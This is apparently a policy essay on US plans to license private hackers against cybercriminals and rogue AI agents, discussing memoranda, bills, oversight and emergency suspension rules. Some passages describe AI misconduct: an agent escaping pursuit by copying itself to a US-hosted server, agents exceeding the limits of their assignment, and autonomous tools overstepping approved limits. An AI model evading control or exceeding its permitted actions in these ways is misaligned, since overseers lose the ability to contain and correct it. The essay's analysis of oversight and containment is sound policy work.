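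By August the policy had changed. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that Trump signed a memorandum letting vetted companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control, the first time any president had publicly endorsed the idea. A company proposes an operation, and other agencies check that it won't interfere with their own operations. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security then coordinate before approving it in writing. The departments may require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

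*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) argues that the memorandum offers companies no apparent financial reward for taking on large legal risks. The memorandum does let them sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats, so a ransomware victim might end up paying for an operation against the gang. The operating procedures were due by 11 October, but four days later the government was still recruiting leaders and had not settled payment or legal protection, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

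The programme would be poorly suited to AI agents even if it were running. The memorandum requires a company to stop an operation and notify the government if it finds that it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States. An agent could therefore end the company's pursuit by copying itself to a rented server in Virginia, at least until the FBI took over.

### Bills to license private hacking

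Some members of Congress want to go further and revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack and capture enemy vessels. Rep. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, proposed a version for hackers in August 2025. The federal government has issued no letters of marque since the War of 1812, apart from an unusual case involving a Goodyear blimp in the Second World War, according to his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025).

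Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The bill would let the president license private hackers to disrupt foreign attackers named in a public registry and seize their assets. Licence holders would post a bond and keep a log of their work for at least five years. The president could take up to 15% of what they recovered to pay for bounties. Nobody could sue them for anything their licence expressly allowed.

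The bill doesn't require officials to approve each operation, and it doesn't assign anyone to read the logs. Its rewards would also draw hackers towards the wrong AI targets, because a scam network has cryptocurrency to seize, while an agent that nobody controls may have no money. The registry lists foreign people, groups and entities, so such an agent probably couldn't be on it anyway. Hardy reports that the bill was making no progress by the time Trump signed his memorandum.

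#### The case for using companies

Supporters point mainly to a shortage of government hackers. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer whom Hardy quotes, argues that the FBI can chase only the most important groups, while the NSA and Cyber Command have other priorities. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (Uren, 2025), he had already welcomed private hacking in some circumstances, though he expected Schweikert's bill to fail as written. He calls Trump's memorandum "unexpectedly measured".

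Companies also see attacks that the government doesn't. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Google and Microsoft already have units that take down criminals' infrastructure by legal means. The researchers would start with a limited trial, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the policy could force Russia either to admit its ties to a gang or to let the gang take the damage.

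#### The case against

The administration stretches the computer crime law's exemption for police work to cover companies working for the government, but Hardy points out that no court has ruled on this. According to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the government generally can't promise to cover a contractor's losses without limit. It can cover some "unusually hazardous" work, but the rules don't specify whether hacking qualifies. A company might still be sued abroad if the intelligence behind an approved plan was wrong, even if its technicians followed the plan.

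The companies best able to help may therefore stay away, according to Leonard Bailey's *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. Bailey doubts that executives will accept such vague risks. Staff could also face retaliation from cartels or foreign governments, which CSIS says companies already worry about.

Choosing targets is even harder. CSIS and Hardy both rule out state-linked groups, but the memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Evil Corp, a Russian gang whose alleged leader also worked for the FSB, might therefore be a permitted target, and an American company could end up attacking people whom Russian intelligence considers its own.

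The shortage of government hackers is a weaker argument for licensing private ones against AI agents than against ordinary crime. The main thing governments lack is access to models, accounts and data centres, and the companies that own them can act there without a licence to hack. Private hackers would add most where an agent runs on a stranger's computer abroad, which is also where a mistake would be most dangerous. Congress should settle liability and try the existing programme on a few simple cases before considering licences.

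### Gold Eagle

The other large project with private companies, Gold Eagle, is purely defensive. Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws in June, and the White House (2026) launched it under that name in July. Companies and agencies report flaws, many of them found by AI, and the clearinghouse ranks them, avoids duplicate searches and helps owners install repairs. It uses existing powers and resources, so it came with no obvious new budget.

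Gold Eagle affects those who carry out disruptions, although it carries out none itself. Each repaired flaw closes a way in for criminals' agents, and possibly one that the FBI or Cyber Command hoped to use against them. The NSA helped to form the clearinghouse, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The White House announcement contains no promise that intelligence agencies will refrain from exploiting a flaw before it is repaired. Such a promise would be worth making, because companies will report fewer flaws if they suspect that agencies will exploit them first.

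### Who checks an operation

Judges approve remote-access warrants but rarely learn how the operations went. Edgar proposes a report back to the court, which would cost little and should list the machines reached, the mistakes made and the programs still running.

Legislatures can review a whole programme rather than a single case, but only if someone tells them about it. The American military has to notify Congress of sensitive operations. The August memorandum requires only an annual report to two White House officials, the homeland security adviser and the national cyber director, with the first due by February 2027. Trump removed Cairncross as national cyber director in November. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that his temporary replacement is Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence. Clayton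 chairs the Super Intelligence Force as well, so much of the checking now depends on him.

CSIS wants the White House to agree with congressional leaders on which committees are responsible, since the programme involves justice, homeland security and intelligence. One joint subcommittee with access to all the records would be better than three committees that each see only some of them.

Inspectors general, who audit American departments from inside, can examine secret operations without publishing the methods. But a president can dismiss them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. A government could partly protect oversight from such dismissals by publishing the basic facts of each operation on a date fixed in advance, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker, and requiring a judge to approve any delay.

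#### Counting what matters

FBI Director Kash Patel said in November 2026 that Operation Blackout, a campaign against scam centres, had seized nearly $17 billion and more than 14,000 devices, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). He also said it had prevented more than $690 million in potential losses. The prevented losses are closer to what the public cares about than the seizures are, but that figure is an estimate of losses that didn't occur, and it comes from the agency that gets the credit for preventing them.

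A fairer test compares attacks before and after an operation with attacks by a similar group that nobody touched. Suppose that agents built on one framework break into 200 organisations a week before a takedown and 120 afterwards, while those built on an untouched framework fall from 200 to 180:

effect of the takedown = (200 − 120) − (200 − 180) = 60 fewer break-ins a week

A simple before-and-after count would have given 80. Even 60 is too high if some attackers moved from the first framework to the second, because their break-ins would raise the comparison figure. Officials should also record how long the drop lasted, how quickly they acted after the first alarm, and how many innocent owners lost service.

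### When there is no time to ask

Some attackers using ARTEX have gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Trump's memorandum requires written approval for every private operation, after checks that involve the State, Treasury and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. CSIS warns that working out whether a group is criminal or state-backed can take months. Daniel told Defense One that he knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and company action in near real time.

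Officials could approve a type of response beforehand instead of each use of it. For rented servers inside the country, a rule might work like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

1. Two independent checks must show that an agent on the server is breaking into a hospital, power company or other listed service.
2. A duty officer may then tell the hosting company to suspend the agent's programs and cut its network links, but not to delete anything.
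3. The order covers at most 50 machines and lapses after 12 hours.
4. A judge reviews it within a day and can have the programs restarted sooner. The owner gets notice at once, with a telephone number to call.

Emergency powers of this kind already exist for collecting information. In Britain, officials can issue an urgent warrant to hack a device, which lapses unless a judicial commissioner approves it within three working days. American officials can begin emergency intelligence surveillance if they apply to a court within seven days. A law for AI agents should set a shorter deadline, since a wrongly suspended business loses money every hour.

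The more damage a mistake could do, the more advance approval a measure should require. A company needs no permission to cancel its own customer's access key. For servers abroad, allied governments could agree in advance to let each other suspend AI agents at named hosting companies, with immediate notice to the host country. These agreements should not cover deleting a model's weights or attacking a rival state's project, because those acts are hard or impossible to reverse, and a rival's training run takes long enough for leaders to meet before acting.

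Some responses will have to happen faster than even a duty officer can act, and governments will want AI to carry them out. The FBI's strategy allows the use of AI agents, subject to human review and legal controls. *License to Hack*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that autonomous tools could exceed their approved limits at machine speed. Written instructions to the AI are weak protection, given how some of OpenAI's agents treated the limits of their assignment in July. It would be safer to put the limits in a separate program that passes on the AI's orders and refuses any that exceed them, such as a 51st suspension when the limit is 50.

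An attacker who learns the rule can also try to trigger it, for example by making a hospital's AI assistant look hostile so that the government switches it off. Officials should therefore keep the exact detection methods secret and exempt critical services from automatic suspension. A person at the hospital would have to confirm any suspension, which would give a real attacker a few more minutes there.
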